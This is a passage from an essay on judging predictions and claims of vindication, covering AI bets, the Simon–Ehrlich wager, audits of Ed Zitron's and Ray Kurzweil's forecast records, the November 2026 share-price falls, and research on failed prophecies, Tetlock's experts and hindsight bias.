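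Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms. On 1 June 2025, Alexander and his opponent would give the best available model five prompts, including one for a llama with a bell on its tail and another for a raven holding a key in its mouth, and generate ten images for each. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one image was correct "in every particular". The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement. They later allowed robots to stand in for people, because some models refused to draw humans.

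Three months later Alexander looked at images from Google's Imagen, counted three successes and announced that he had won. Readers objected that Imagen still hadn't got the pictures quite right. Edwin Chen, whose company Surge employs people to label data for AI developers, had his staff grade the images, and they accepted only one of the five. They thought the bell looked more like a globe and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew the claim. In January 2024 Surge accepted two, which angered people in a prediction market who had expected a third. On 1 June 2025 ChatGPT's 4o model got all five right at the first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and attributed the colour of the ball to the picture's yellow tint.

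The agreed date protected both men. Vitor did not have to accept a generous reading of blurry pictures, and Alexander could still win under the same terms after his first claim was wrong. That claim, made in 2022, was also premature, since the terms provided for a single test in 2025.

The two men had staked equal sums, so the bet showed only that Alexander thought success more likely than not and that Vitor thought it less likely. If their probabilities were 55% and 45%, the result favors Alexander's forecast over Vitor's by 1.2 to 1. If they were 95% and 5%, it does so by 19 to 1. The terms also didn't specify how the AI had to succeed. Alexander took the result as support for his view that understanding is just matching deeper patterns, though he admitted that 4o still failed on a longer prompt. In the comments at Astral Codex Ten, a reply apparently from Marcus objected that his 2022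 claim had been about scaling up training data alone. The bet can't settle that dispute, because an AI could have produced the pictures by scaling up training data alone or by other means.

### The price of five metals

The best-known bet of this kind was about metal prices. The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened his 1968 book *The Population Bomb* by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. The economist Julian Simon (not the Herbert Simon of the chess prediction) believed that human ingenuity would keep making resources more plentiful. In 1980 he let Ehrlich choose any raw materials and any period longer than a year. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the total price, adjusted for inflation, had risen by September 1990, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it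 had fallen, they would pay him.

The world's population grew by more than 800 million in those ten years, and the inflation-adjusted prices of all five metals fell. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Simon was also lucky. Economists who later re-ran the bet over every ten-year period since 1900 found that Ehrlich would have won more than half of them. He would have won easily between 2000 and 2010, when Chinese demand drove up the price of metals. Suppose a careful believer in scarcity should have given rising prices a 65% chance in 1980, and a careful follower of Simon 40%. The fall in prices then favours Simon's view by only 1.7 to 1 (0.60 / 0.35), which is much weaker evidence than the bet's fame suggests. But Ehrlich had been much more confident than 65%, and had mocked Simon's offer as too good to miss, so the result is stronger evidence against his confidence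 than against the idea that resources can run short.

Ehrlich paid promptly but did not change his mind. He compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says all is well so far as he passes the tenth floor. That is a fair objection to any bet with a closing date, even one of 20 or 50 years, but Ehrlich had accepted the date. On the famines, he and his wife Anne wrote in 2009 that the most serious flaw of *The Population Bomb* was probably its optimism about the future. They described its scenarios as stories to help people think, which was true of the scenarios but not of the book's opening announcement. Later editions had moved the deadline for the famines to the 1980s. In 2015 Ehrlich told the New York Times that timing means something very different to an ecologist than to an average person, but he gave no new date by which anyone could check his forecast.

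The two men tried to arrange a second bet in 1995. Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider proposed 15 trends, including higher temperatures and less cropland per person. Simon refused because he expected people's lives to improve whatever happened to those trends, and he wanted to bet on things like life expectancy. Both positions were reasonable, since Simon's win on metals hadn't shown that the environment was healthy, and a win for Ehrlich on most of the 15 trends wouldn't have shown that people were worse off.

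### Writing a bet that holds up

Christiano and Yudkowsky had the same difficulty. They disagreed about the whole course of AI, but the only clear-cut question they could find was about a school mathematics contest. Christiano was also willing to bet that the world economy would double within some four-year period before any AI catastrophe, but if Yudkowsky was right, he would win the bet only just before the world ended, too late to make much use of the money.

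When two people do find a question, most later disputes come from things they could have written down. Suppose they disagree about whether AI will handle week-long programming tasks by the end of 2027. They might agree on this:

> The answer is yes if METR publishes, by 31 March 2028, an 80% time horizon of at least 40 hours for any AI model that existed on 31 December 2027. Unreleased models count. If METR has stopped publishing these estimates or has changed its method, a judge we have both named decides from the closest available evidence, and we accept the decision. Neither of us claims victory before METR publishes such a figure or the deadline passes.

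The extra three months allow for the delay between building a model and testing it. The clause about METR covers the possibility that a measure disappears before the question is settled, as OpenAI's persuasion rating did. The terms should also say how much human help and prior exposure to the test the AI is allowed. A reader of *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* raised the second point, suspecting that any winning model would have trained on very similar problems.

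The judge can test the criteria before the bet begins. If Gwern had graded a few doubtful pictures in June 2022, Alexander and Vitor would have known how clearly a picture had to show a bell. For prices and other quantities that fluctuate, an average over several years is safer than a single day's figure, and several small bets with different closing dates are safer still.

Both people should also publish their probabilities, since the stakes show only which side of the odds each is on. Each should write down, as Christiano did, which larger beliefs would change and by how much. If someone would change nothing after losing, the question does not test the disagreement.

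## Checking a claim to have been proved right

Most commentators on AI have never made a formal bet or joined a forecasting panel. They make predictions in posts, talks and interviews over many years, and when one of them claims to have been right, the evidence is usually a few remarks they picked themselves. The fall in technology shares in November 2026 prompted several such claims. A reader can test such a claim only by also looking at the speaker's other predictions, including the forgotten ones.

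### How to audit a record

The auditor starts by searching everything the person has published and listing every prediction that has a date or can be tested in some other way. A list made from memory is unreliable because people remember the most striking hits and misses.

The auditor should then decide what each grade means before giving any. In *Everything Daniel Has Said About AI Since 2016, Graded by His AI*, Daniel Miessler had an AI grade ten years of his own remarks. Readers noticed that seven of the ten grades in the first version counted a prediction as right in some way, so a grader picking grades at random would have reported 70% success. The revised version has five grades and gives no credit for a prediction that is still open.

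A forecast's outcome and the reasoning behind it need to be judged separately, because someone can be right by luck or wrong despite a sound argument. A lucky success is weak evidence that the person's next prediction will be right.

Finally, the auditor asks what a simple rule would have predicted, such as "the present trend will continue". Without this comparison, the easiest way to get a high score is to predict the obvious. In 2022 the programmer and blogger Dan Luu reviewed the records of well-known futurists and of a few other people he remembered as good forecasters. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by making very conservative predictions and taking the other side of other people's bad bets. Steve Yegge, a programmer, scored only 50%, but Luu thought his general picture of the future quite accurate, so the percentages don't show whose predictions a reader would learn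 more from.

### Luu's audit of Ed Zitron

Ed Zitron, whose newsletter has nearly 115,000 subscribers, has argued since March 2024 that AI is a financial bubble. Luu checked how his predictions had turned out in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026). Luu had seen a Reddit post mocking the predictions and wondered whether its author had picked the worst ones, so he asked ChatGPT for a list without steering it towards successes or failures. He read or skimmed the posts it linked to, and discarded predictions that were untestable or bound to come true.

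Most of the predictions below come from Luu's audit, two of them as quoted in Tsai's *Ed Zitron’s AI Predictions* (2026). The claim that AI had peaked is from The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*, and the one about Sora is from 余曉惠's *AI泡沫雷曼時刻將至？* ("Is the AI bubble's Lehman moment near?").

| Zitron's prediction | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI is at or past its peak and isn't getting much more efficient (2024) | Progress sped up, and GPT-4-level answers became about 1,000 times cheaper | Wrong |
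| Meta is dying, and Google and Microsoft no longer know how to grow (2024) | Their revenues grew by 15 to 22% in 2025 | Wrong so far |
| OpenAI's video generator Sora will be hard to turn into a business (2024) | OpenAI ended it in March 2026 | Right |
| Google's target of 500 million Gemini users by the end of 2025 is absurd | Gemini reached 750 million | Wrong |
| Cursor, an AI programming tool, will sell cheaply, and $10 billion isn't plausible | It sold for $60 billion | Wrong |
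| The bubble will pop "No later than Q2 2026" | The Nasdaq share index set a record in October 2026 | Wrong about the date |
| OpenAI will either collapse within 12 to 24 months or raise a lot more money | It raised $122 billion | Right, but nearly certain beforehand |

Luu left the last one out of his grading. Everyone knew that OpenAI was spending more than it earned, so it had to raise money or fail. Including it would have made little difference to a proper score. If Zitron and his opponents would all have put the chance at 99.9%, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the result is not evidence for either side.

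For the three big companies, a simple rule is to expect the last full year's growth rate to continue. In 2023, the last full year before Zitron spoke, revenue grew by 16% at Meta, 9% at Google's parent company Alphabet and 12% at Microsoft. Following the rule would have underestimated growth, because the 2025 figures were 22%, 15% and 17%, and all three companies grew faster still in the first half of 2026. Zitron could find a little support in Meta's operating profit, whose growth slowed sharply from 48% in 2024 to 10% in the first half of 2026. Even so, Meta was still making more money than ever.

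Luu gave Zitron's reasoning as low a grade as the outcomes of his predictions. Zitron's evidence that Meta was dying included a fall in Facebook's monthly users, taken from an outside tracking firm, although most other estimates showed an increase. Two of his claims about Google also conflict, because a company desperate enough to push AI into every product could easily have reached 500 million Gemini users that way. The journalist Timothy B. Lee checked a spreadsheet in which Zitron had added up Anthropic's revenue for 2025. The total, $3.6 billion, seemed too low to fit the company's own statements, but the spreadsheet left out ten days in February, counted ten days in March twice and treated two months in the autumn as one. Correcting these errors removed the discrepancy.

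Zitron also sounded very sure. He wrote that Google should have fired its chief executive over the Gemini target. Luu thinks some of Zitron's wording implies 99.9999% confidence, which would carry a logarithmic penalty of 13.8 for each wrong forecast. Zitron gave no numbers, so the 99.9999% is Luu's interpretation of angry prose. But even 90% confidence would carry a penalty of 2.3 for each wrong forecast, and Zitron was wrong repeatedly.

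Zitron gave his date for the bubble when someone asked him to guess, but he set a firm limit. It passed on 30 June 2026, while shares were still rising towards a record. If historians decide that the bubble burst that November, his prediction will have missed by about four months, a much smaller error than Herbert Simon's on chess, but it was still false. His prediction about Cursor concerned its price, which was six times the figure he had called implausible. A defender might say that a buyer can overpay during a bubble, which could be true but would not make the prediction correct.

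### Replies and defences

Zitron appears not to have answered Luu. At about the time of the audit, *The AI Hater's Manifesto* (Zitron, 2026) answered a different criticism, that he had never used the technology. He described getting a language model to fix a Minecraft add-on after half an hour of trying, and accepted that such tools can speed up small tasks. Asked to imagine what they could do in a year, he guessed "the same thing", a prediction readers can check in August 2027.

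He has otherwise become more careful about dates. Luu quotes him as deciding that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time", though he stood by his prediction, and says he made fewer dated claims afterwards. In *AI Bubble 2027*, a 2025 essay that lists conditions for a burst, Zitron was reluctant to give a timeline but mocked *AI 2027* for not committing to a prediction. Zitron's *The Rot-Bomb Bubble* (1 December 2026) described $4 trillion of "time-bombs" on the books of nine AI and technology companies, mostly promises to pay for data centres and equipment, and said nobody knew when they might go off. The worry may be justified, since by Zitron's account about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue in its 2026 financial year came from OpenAI. But without a date or a size, no event can prove the prediction wrong.

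Zitron makes the same complaint about the industry in IT Brew's *‘Complete hogwash’*, where he objects that AI companies promise profits in 2030 because that is just far enough away to be impossible to check. The complaint has some force, although people will be able to check the promise in 2030. His estimate in the same interview is more testable. He says the companies that rent out computing power for AI would need at least $200 billion a year in revenue for their business to make sense. If he added a year to that figure, his critics and supporters would have a definite prediction to check.

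Luu read long online discussions to find out how Zitron's supporters defend him. Many either said that critics never addressed his points or denied that he had made the failed predictions. Others said he was early, not wrong. That could defend a claim about share prices, but it makes no sense for his claim that models had stopped improving, because the models released afterwards were better.

Better defences of Zitron concern money. One supporter, whom Tsai quotes, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to earn enough to meet their commitments, because programmers will switch to cheaper models, and that a glut of data centres could hurt insurers and private lenders. Neither claim has been settled. In a discussion started by simianwords, who had collected Zitron's failed claims from 2024, another defender argued that his analysis matters rather than his predictions, because nobody can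 time the end of a bubble. People can know that shares are too expensive without knowing when they will fall, but that is a reason for Zitron not to have named a quarter, and it doesn't excuse the errors in his analysis.

The Argument traced how Zitron's analysis had changed. In 2024 he argued that businesses had little use for AI and that it would have to improve greatly to pay for itself. The Argument considered this reasonable at the time. AI then improved, and businesses began paying for it. By 2026 he was alleging instead that AI companies' revenue figures were fraudulent. Accounting fraud is possible, but when someone keeps a conclusion after the original reasons for it have failed, a reader should ask what evidence would change that person's mind.

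Luu's audit isn't a complete record, because ChatGPT chose the candidate predictions, and Luu, who was openly contemptuous of the material, graded them alone. He has already corrected one entry, which he had read as a prediction about GPT-5 when it was probably about the earlier GPT-4.5, and he expects that other mistakes remain. Small mistakes wouldn't change the general verdict that Zitron's record is poor, but they make the exact score less reliable than that verdict. Nick Heer, in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*, accepted the verdict and added that financial experts and more careful journalists have raised many of the same concerns about AI spending. Zitron's failed predictions therefore don't discredit their concerns.

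### Kurzweil's 86% and Luu's 7%

The futurist Ray Kurzweil has predicted for decades that technological progress will accelerate, and says 86% of his predictions have been accurate. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis repeated the claim, saying that 115 of 147 predictions were correct and 12 more were "essentially correct", meaning a year or two off. Luu graded the Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions that Diamandis had cited, using an archived copy from the time, and found that 7% were accurate.

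Leniency about dates explains little of this gap, though one could object that Luu was too strict. If someone in 1960 predicts an unlikely event for 2010 and it happens in 2011, a strict grader marks the prediction false, as if the event had never happened. But even without the 12 predictions that came true late, Kurzweil's own count would be 115 out of 147, or 78%. Most of the disagreement must be about what the predictions meant, whether the world matched them, or which predictions to count. Luu treats the two lists as the same, but it isn't clear that the Wikipedia list contains exactly the 147 predictions that Kurzweil graded.

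Luu also refused to grade anything a futurist had said "may" happen, but criticised futurists for being too certain. Leaving out hedged statements makes anyone's record look more certain than it was. But a statement that something "may" happen cannot fail, so counting it as a success would be worse. The best solution would have been for the futurists to give probabilities.

Even with more graders, the score can depend on how their marks are combined. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, had 34 volunteers mark 105 predictions that Kurzweil had made for 2019, on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). The average mark rounds to "true" for only three predictions (3%), while the most common mark is "true" for 14 (13%). Both results are far closer to Luu's figure than to Kurzweil's, though they concern a different set of predictions.

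Kurzweil's reasoning about life expectancy shows where some of the misses came from. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year and would add more than a year annually within ten years. Life expectancy would then rise faster than people aged. Luu found that the real gains had been 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, but only 0.1 among the longest-lived groups, which matter most for a claim about the upper limit. In the 15 years to 2016, Kurzweil's date slipped 18 years, from 2011 to 2029, and he was still using the method that had produced the first date.

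### The essay behind AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* is often the first reason people give for taking AI 2027 seriously. An audit would have to grade its whole year-by-year story, not only the famous predictions about export controls, training costs and propaganda. For example, the essay predicted that AI would match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025. Meta's program Cicero was already beating most human players in November 2022, so Kokotajlo was too cautious on this point.

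Kokotajlo's correct predictions also differ in difficulty. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report had forecast spending on AI training fairly well by extending trends, so predicting training runs that cost $100 million needed no special insight. He could not have predicted American controls on chip exports by extending a trend, so he deserves more credit for that forecast.

Readers should also consider that they may have heard of the essay only because its forecasts did well. Suppose 200 people wrote detailed AI forecasts in 2021, and ten of them had real skill. If a skilled writer had a 20% chance of doing as well as Kokotajlo and an unskilled one had a 2% chance, about two skilled and four unskilled writers would succeed. Only about a third of the writers known for their success would be skilled, even though a skilled writer was ten times as likely to succeed. These numbers are invented, but the same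 effect occurs whenever people become famous because of a good result.

Kokotajlo's predictions from after he became well known don't have this problem, because people were already watching. AI 2027 described the coding agents of early 2026 well, and that description is, prediction for prediction, better evidence of his skill than the 2021 essay. Neither tests his claims about an intelligence explosion, since the 2021 essay stops before one begins.

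### The share-price falls of November 2026

In the first week of November 2026 the Nasdaq fell 5.5% and entered a correction, a drop of at least 10% from a recent peak. Robertson's *Michael Burry vindicated as Nebius stock drops over 17%* was one of the first claims of vindication. Burry, an investor famous for betting against American housing before the 2008 crisis, had bet against several AI companies, including Nebius, which rents out computing power. He had disclosed that bet at $212 a share and added to it at $247. The price had since dropped to about $128, roughly 40% below the first price and 48% below the second.

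Burry's bet that Nebius shares would fall was a specific prediction, and it succeeded. But his main reason for it was a wider argument that the shortage of chips would turn into a glut within two years. Nebius fell because some of its computing capacity would arrive late, which reduced its expected revenue for the year. Its revenue for the quarter was still nearly seven times that of a year earlier. A company that can't get capacity running fast enough is hardly evidence of a glut. The two years are not over, so it is too early to judge the wider argument.

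According to Asianet Newsable's *Ed Zitron Calls Anthropic IPO ‘Exit Liquidity’*, Zitron told CNBC after the falls that things were "only going to keep going down", but that he didn't know how far. He also asked how OpenAI would get through the next six months. If OpenAI fails by May 2027, some people will remember that question as a prediction, even though he didn't make one.

Gary Marcus had claimed partial success before November. *The Generative AI Fizzle™* lists warnings he had been giving for three years: that no company would have a lasting technical advantage, that language models would become interchangeable commodities, that price wars would follow, and that profits would be hard to make. He thought events had gone this way, but he cautioned that one day's market prices show little and that AI shares might decline slowly instead of crashing.

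His financial warnings have held up fairly well. The thousandfold fall in the cost of GPT-4-level answers fits a price war, although cheaper ways of running the models also contributed. According to an Epoch AI analysis reported in The Argument, OpenAI made money running GPT-5, but not enough to repay the cost of developing it before the next model replaced it. His claim about commodities is more doubtful. Anthropic's monthly revenue rose from $700 million in December 2025 to at least $2.3 billion in April 2026, while cheaper models were available. Many of its customers evidently did not consider those models equivalent.

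Marcus's credit here does not extend to his predictions about what AI can do. Prices and profits may be low because several companies have learned to build very good models. He was wrong to dismiss the forecast of rapid progress in mathematics as fantasy. His claim that AGI won't arrive in 2027, made when AI 2027 moved its dates, is still open. A fall in share prices reflects what investors expect companies to earn, so it is some evidence for his financial warnings but almost none about the abilities of the next model.

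The writer Ted Gioia declared in October 2025, a year before the Nasdaq's record, that the bubble had burst. That was a claim about the present, so the events of November 2026 cannot make it true. Even after the 5.5% drop, the index was slightly higher than on any day in October 2025. Someone who sold technology shares on reading Gioia's announcement would have missed the whole rise and gained nothing from the fall.

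Corrections are also common. The Nasdaq had corrections in the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2025, and recovered from both. A person who predicted a sharp fall in technology shares every January would have been right three years running without knowing anything about AI. A critic of AI therefore deserves credit only for a prediction more exact than "there will be a correction within a year or so".

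### The forecaster's dilemma

Newspapers tend to look back at market forecasts after a crash and rarely after a calm month, which makes the people who predicted a crash look best. In *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2017), the statistician Sebastian Lerch and colleagues showed that judging forecasters only on the occasions when something extreme happened rewards exaggeration, even with a scoring rule that normally rewards honesty.

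Three hypothetical forecasters each state the chance of a crash every month for 100 months, and a crash occurs in five of those months. The first, an alarmist, always says 80%. The second, who knows only how often crashes happen, always says 5%. The third recognises some of the danger signs and says 30% in ten of the months, three of which have a crash, and 2% in the other 90. The table shows their average Brier penalties, where lower is better.

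| Forecaster | Crash months only | All 100 months |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 80% | 0.04 | 0.610 |
| Always says 5% | 0.90 | 0.048 |
| Says 30% or 2%, depending on the signs | 0.68 | 0.041 |

After a crash, the alarmist looks like a genius and the other two look complacent. But over the whole period, the alarmist is by far the worst forecaster, and the one who reads the danger signs is the best. A forecaster who believes the chance of a crash is 5%, but knows that reporters will call only after a crash, has an incentive to say 80% instead.

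Looking only at calm months would be just as misleading, because someone who always said zero would score best. A fair check counts every occasion, or at least selects occasions by what the forecaster said rather than by what happened. Counting all 100 of the alarmist's warnings shows that 95 were false alarms. Where extreme events matter most, Lerch and colleagues recommend scores that give more weight to the part of the forecast covering those events but still include the quiet periods.

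Econlib's *99 lead balloons* gives a similar example about bubbles. Its author, who doesn't believe bubbles exist, imagines the economist Tyler Cowen predicting once a month for 99 months that one will burst, and imagines mocking each prediction. Even so, he is confident that he would lose the argument in public.

By April 2026, The Argument could link to six occasions on which Zitron had said the AI bubble was about to burst. If it turns out that the bubble burst in November, he will look far-sighted only if an interviewer quotes his most recent warning and leaves out the earlier ones. Similarly, an enthusiast who says every year that AI is about to astonish the world will look wise after a breakthrough, so a reader should ask what they said in the other years.

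## Why people claim vindication and how missed dates affect trust

Many people who wrongly claim to have been right about AI probably believe what they say. Psychologists have studied reactions to failed predictions for seventy years, and much of their research suggests that people sincerely deceive themselves, although the most famous study no longer supports its original conclusion.

### The flood of 1954

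In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife in a Chicago suburb, announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers. No saucer came, and early on the 21st Martin reported a new message from space that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light.

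*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reported that the group it studied had mostly avoided publicity before the predicted date and sought it eagerly afterwards. It concluded that people who have given up a great deal for a belief, and who have other believers around them, may hold it more fervently after events refute it and try to win converts to reassure themselves. Festinger called the discomfort behind this *cognitive dissonance*. Later scholars used the idea to explain the growth of several religions, including Christianity.

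In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025), Thomas Kelly compared the book with the researchers' notes, which had recently become available in Festinger's papers. The group had been recruiting for months before the flood date. In August, Charles Laughead, a doctor and Martin's leading follower, sent out a letter about the prophecy. The book says nobody published it, but a magazine printed it in September. The notes also describe "real proselytizing" of five teenage boys before the flood was due. Early in December, Martin spent over an hour explaining her beliefs to a cemetery plot salesman, and on 18 December she spent an hour and a half explaining them to an air force sergeant. The book treats the first visit as part of a quiet period and the second as a sign of new zeal.

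The researchers had also influenced the events they were observing. Martin's followers revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night the prophecy failed, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain it, walked out, and asked Laughead to help him with his doubts. Laughead replied that he had given up everything and could not let himself doubt. Riecken then went back inside and declared that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message about the cancelled flood.

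The group soon broke up. Martin went on teaching for decades, but Kelly found no defence of the prophecy in the 24 volumes of her teachings that later followers compiled. In 1955 Martin told a flying saucer magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted instead. Kelly counts Martin's remark as recanting, but both remarks also redefine the prediction, which is a common way to avoid admitting that it failed.

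Later researchers mostly failed to find that failed prophecies strengthen conviction or recruiting in other groups. A 1962 study of a Pentecostal group found no lasting surge in either. A 1983 study found that a failed date weakened a Baha'i group, and failed dates reduced recruiting among Jehovah's Witnesses. Two influential reviews still concluded that religious groups usually survive failed prophecies. Kelly replies that groups that survive are easier to find and study than groups that vanish. One of the reviews gave five examples of survival. According to Kelly, two of those groups fell apart immediately, one lost many members, and nobody can establish what happened to another.

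*Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (SocraticGadfly, 2025) quotes a report in The Debrief that Kelly's work exposes serious ethical breaches but that some people doubt it overturns everything built on *When Prophecy Fails*. A commenter in the discussion *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, who had read neither the book nor the archive, suspected Kelly of overstating how much they differ. Kelly's evidence about recruiting and Riecken's interference is strong because it comes from the researchers' notes, but the evidence about what the members privately believed afterwards is weaker because most of them remain anonymous.

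The theory of cognitive dissonance is also based on many laboratory experiments, so it doesn't depend on the book alone, but those experiments have had problems too. In 2024 researchers in 39 laboratories repeated a classic version in which people write an essay against their own opinion. The writers' opinions did shift, but the shift was no larger when they felt they had chosen freely to write the essay, even though the theory predicts that it should be.

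The case still supports a more modest claim, that people can abandon a dated prediction and keep the worldview behind it. Martin and the Laugheads stopped believing in the flood but went on believing in messages from space, and in May 1955 the Laugheads waited for another saucer that a different psychic had predicted. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much of the worldview rested on the prediction.

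### How political experts explained their misses

Philip Tetlock's research on political experts is a better guide to how forecasters behave, because he recorded their predictions beforehand and did not interfere with the outcome. From the mid-1980s he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. The estimates were typically of whether something would stay the same, increase or decrease. In his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock reported that the experts had done worse than simple rules that extended past trends.

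Tetlock also went back to some of the experts after their deadlines had passed. They had made predictions about questions such as the fate of the Soviet Communist Party and whether Quebec would leave Canada. Those who had been 80% confident were right only about half the time. Few of those who were wrong concluded that their theories were mistaken, and Tetlock sorted their explanations into seven defences.

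| Defence | What the expert says |
|---|---|
| Conditions not met | The forecast assumed something that never happened |
| Outside shock | Nobody could have foreseen the event that interfered |
| Almost right | The predicted outcome very nearly happened |
| Off on timing | It will still happen, only later |
| Politics is unpredictable | No forecast of this kind means much |
| The right mistake | Erring in the other direction would have been more dangerous |
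| Bad luck | Unlikely things sometimes happen |

Any of these defences can be true. In 1995 Quebec voters rejected independence by 50.6% to 49.4%, so an expert who had predicted secession could fairly say that it almost happened. Tetlock objected that experts used the defences selectively. Those whose confident predictions had failed relied on them heavily, while those who had been right seldom asked whether they had almost been wrong. According to a review quoted by Daily Speculations, the experts examined evidence against their theories much more strictly than evidence for them.

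The experts Tetlock called hedgehogs, who explain events with one big theory, used the defences most. Foxes, who draw on many ideas and doubt all of them a little, used them less and revised their beliefs more. According to CXO Advisory's summary of the book, Tetlock compared the experts' revisions with the change that their own earlier probabilities required. He calculated the required change using likelihood ratios, and the same calculation applies to a missed AI date.

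AI forecasters and their supporters have used several of these defences. Herbert Simon used the first when he complained that too few people worked on computer chess. Ray Kurzweil's category of "essentially correct" predictions is close to the third, and supporters of Ed Zitron who say he is early are using the fourth.

Vague wording makes a forecast easier to defend. Tetlock and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, depending on context. Forecasts that hold "all else equal" are also hard to refute, because other conditions never stay equal outside a laboratory.

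Sometimes every side claims to have been right about an event that none of them predicted. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls that in the 1980s American liberals feared Ronald Reagan was driving the Soviet Union back towards Stalinism, while conservatives thought it could be contained but would never change. Neither group expected Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. Afterwards nearly everyone felt vindicated. Conservatives said American pressure had forced the change, and liberals said a failing economy would have brought it about anyway.

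Bryan Caplan's *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence* notes that, in Tetlock's work from the 1990s, the experts' political sympathies also shaped their views of the past. Liberals, for example, were more willing to believe that small changes in events could have made the Soviet Union much better. An expert who is flexible enough about what might have happened can fit almost any outcome to a theory.

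### Remembering what one expected

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people can misjudge an old forecast even if they never made one themselves. He gave participants a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. He told one group nothing about how the war ended. He told each of the other groups that a particular outcome had occurred, which was false for most of them. He then asked everyone how likely each outcome had been, given only the events described.

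People who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the average was 21% among people who did not know the ending and 38% among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. Participants told of different endings also picked out different facts in the account as important, so each group could see reasons to expect its own ending. Fischhoff named the effect "creeping determinism", and psychologists now call it *hindsight bias*.

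With Ruth Beyth, he then tested people's memories of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students in Israel estimated the chances of events such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao Zedong. Later they tried to recall their estimates. Most remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they thought had happened, and many remembered them as lower for events they thought had not.

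Suppose a sceptic gives an AI milestone a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and a forecaster gives it 40%. If the milestone hasn't arrived by then, the likelihood ratio favours the sceptic by only 0.75 / 0.60, or 1.25 to 1. But if the sceptic remembers saying 5% and remembers the forecaster saying 90%, the ratio appears to be 0.95 / 0.10, or 9.5 to 1, and the sceptic will sincerely feel vindicated. Forecasters whose milestone arrives early can make the same mistake, and only a written record of the original probabilities guards against it.

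### What audiences reward

Audiences could limit the harm from forecasters' errors of memory by correcting them, but they often encourage confident claims instead. CXO Advisory's summary of Tetlock's book mentions that the media prefer decisive, flamboyant hedgehogs to equivocal foxes. The review quoted by Daily Speculations adds that the more famous the forecaster, the more overblown the forecasts. Fame and exaggeration probably cause each other.

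Experiments support part of this. In 2004 Paul Price and Eric Stone had people choose between two hypothetical financial advisers who predicted whether shares would rise. One gave sensible probabilities, and the other gave probabilities more extreme than the results justified. People tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to think this adviser knew more.

In 2018, Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons reported eleven studies of more than 4,800 people. Participants disliked advisers who said they were "not sure", but did not object to advisers who gave a range or a numerical probability. When asked to choose, they picked the adviser who gave uncertain advice more often than the one who gave certain advice. A forecaster can therefore say "35%" confidently and lose little trust. The pressure towards false certainty may come more from editors, titles and social media, which omit the probability,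 than from listeners who hear it.

Someone whose date has passed can set a new one, give up the prediction or say nothing. Setting a new date is easiest in the short run, because supporters can keep their general view and the forecaster can keep their money and attention. The radio preacher Harold Camping predicted that the faithful would rise to heaven on 21 May 2011. When nothing visible happened, he announced two days later that a spiritual judgement had taken place and that the world would end that October. In March 2012 he called his predictions sinful and gave up setting dates.

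Retractions also give opponents something to quote. Gary Marcus, for example, treated Daniel Kokotajlo's November 2025 post about slower progress as a concession. Forecasters will publish fewer honest revisions if critics treat every one as an admission of defeat.

Some people do admit mistakes. In *Daily AI Report from D.C.*, Twyman writes that Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, decided early in 2026 that AI was in a slump, then said publicly within about two months that he had been wrong. Twyman says the evidence that changed Wiblin's mind included Anthropic's growth and programmers' reactions to Claude Opus 4.5. Admitting the mistake was probably easier for Wiblin than for someone whose reputation rests on one prediction, because he can change his mind and still host his podcast.

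Headlines make the problem worse because a reversal is more newsworthy than a stable forecast. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, like the newspapers, reported a delayed doomsday, and joked that the old prediction had been too pessimistic for anyone who enjoys the human race. It noted that 2027 had never been a certainty, but called it the forecasters' "central estimate", which suggests a median, when it had been their most likely year.

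Selection also affects which forecasts people see. Commenters on *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observed that AI 2027 and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* each had its own website, and that AI 2027 also had animated graphics, a well-known co-author and a YouTube video. Forecasts with later dates had nothing comparable. One commenter, who kept hearing worries about AGI in the next few years, had not known that many people in the field expected it in the 2030s. The public therefore sees the earliest dates, and will judge the whole field by them when they pass.

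### AI forecasters and doomsday groups

Critics sometimes compare people who warn about AI with Martin's followers. *On January 1 2030 there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the community insular and its talk of AGI millennialist, meaning that it resembles religious expectation of a new age. The proposal discussed on LessWrong, *Consider chilling out in 2028*, is by someone who joined that community in 2011 and makes the comparison more sympathetically. It likens warnings about AI to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever but actually repeats.

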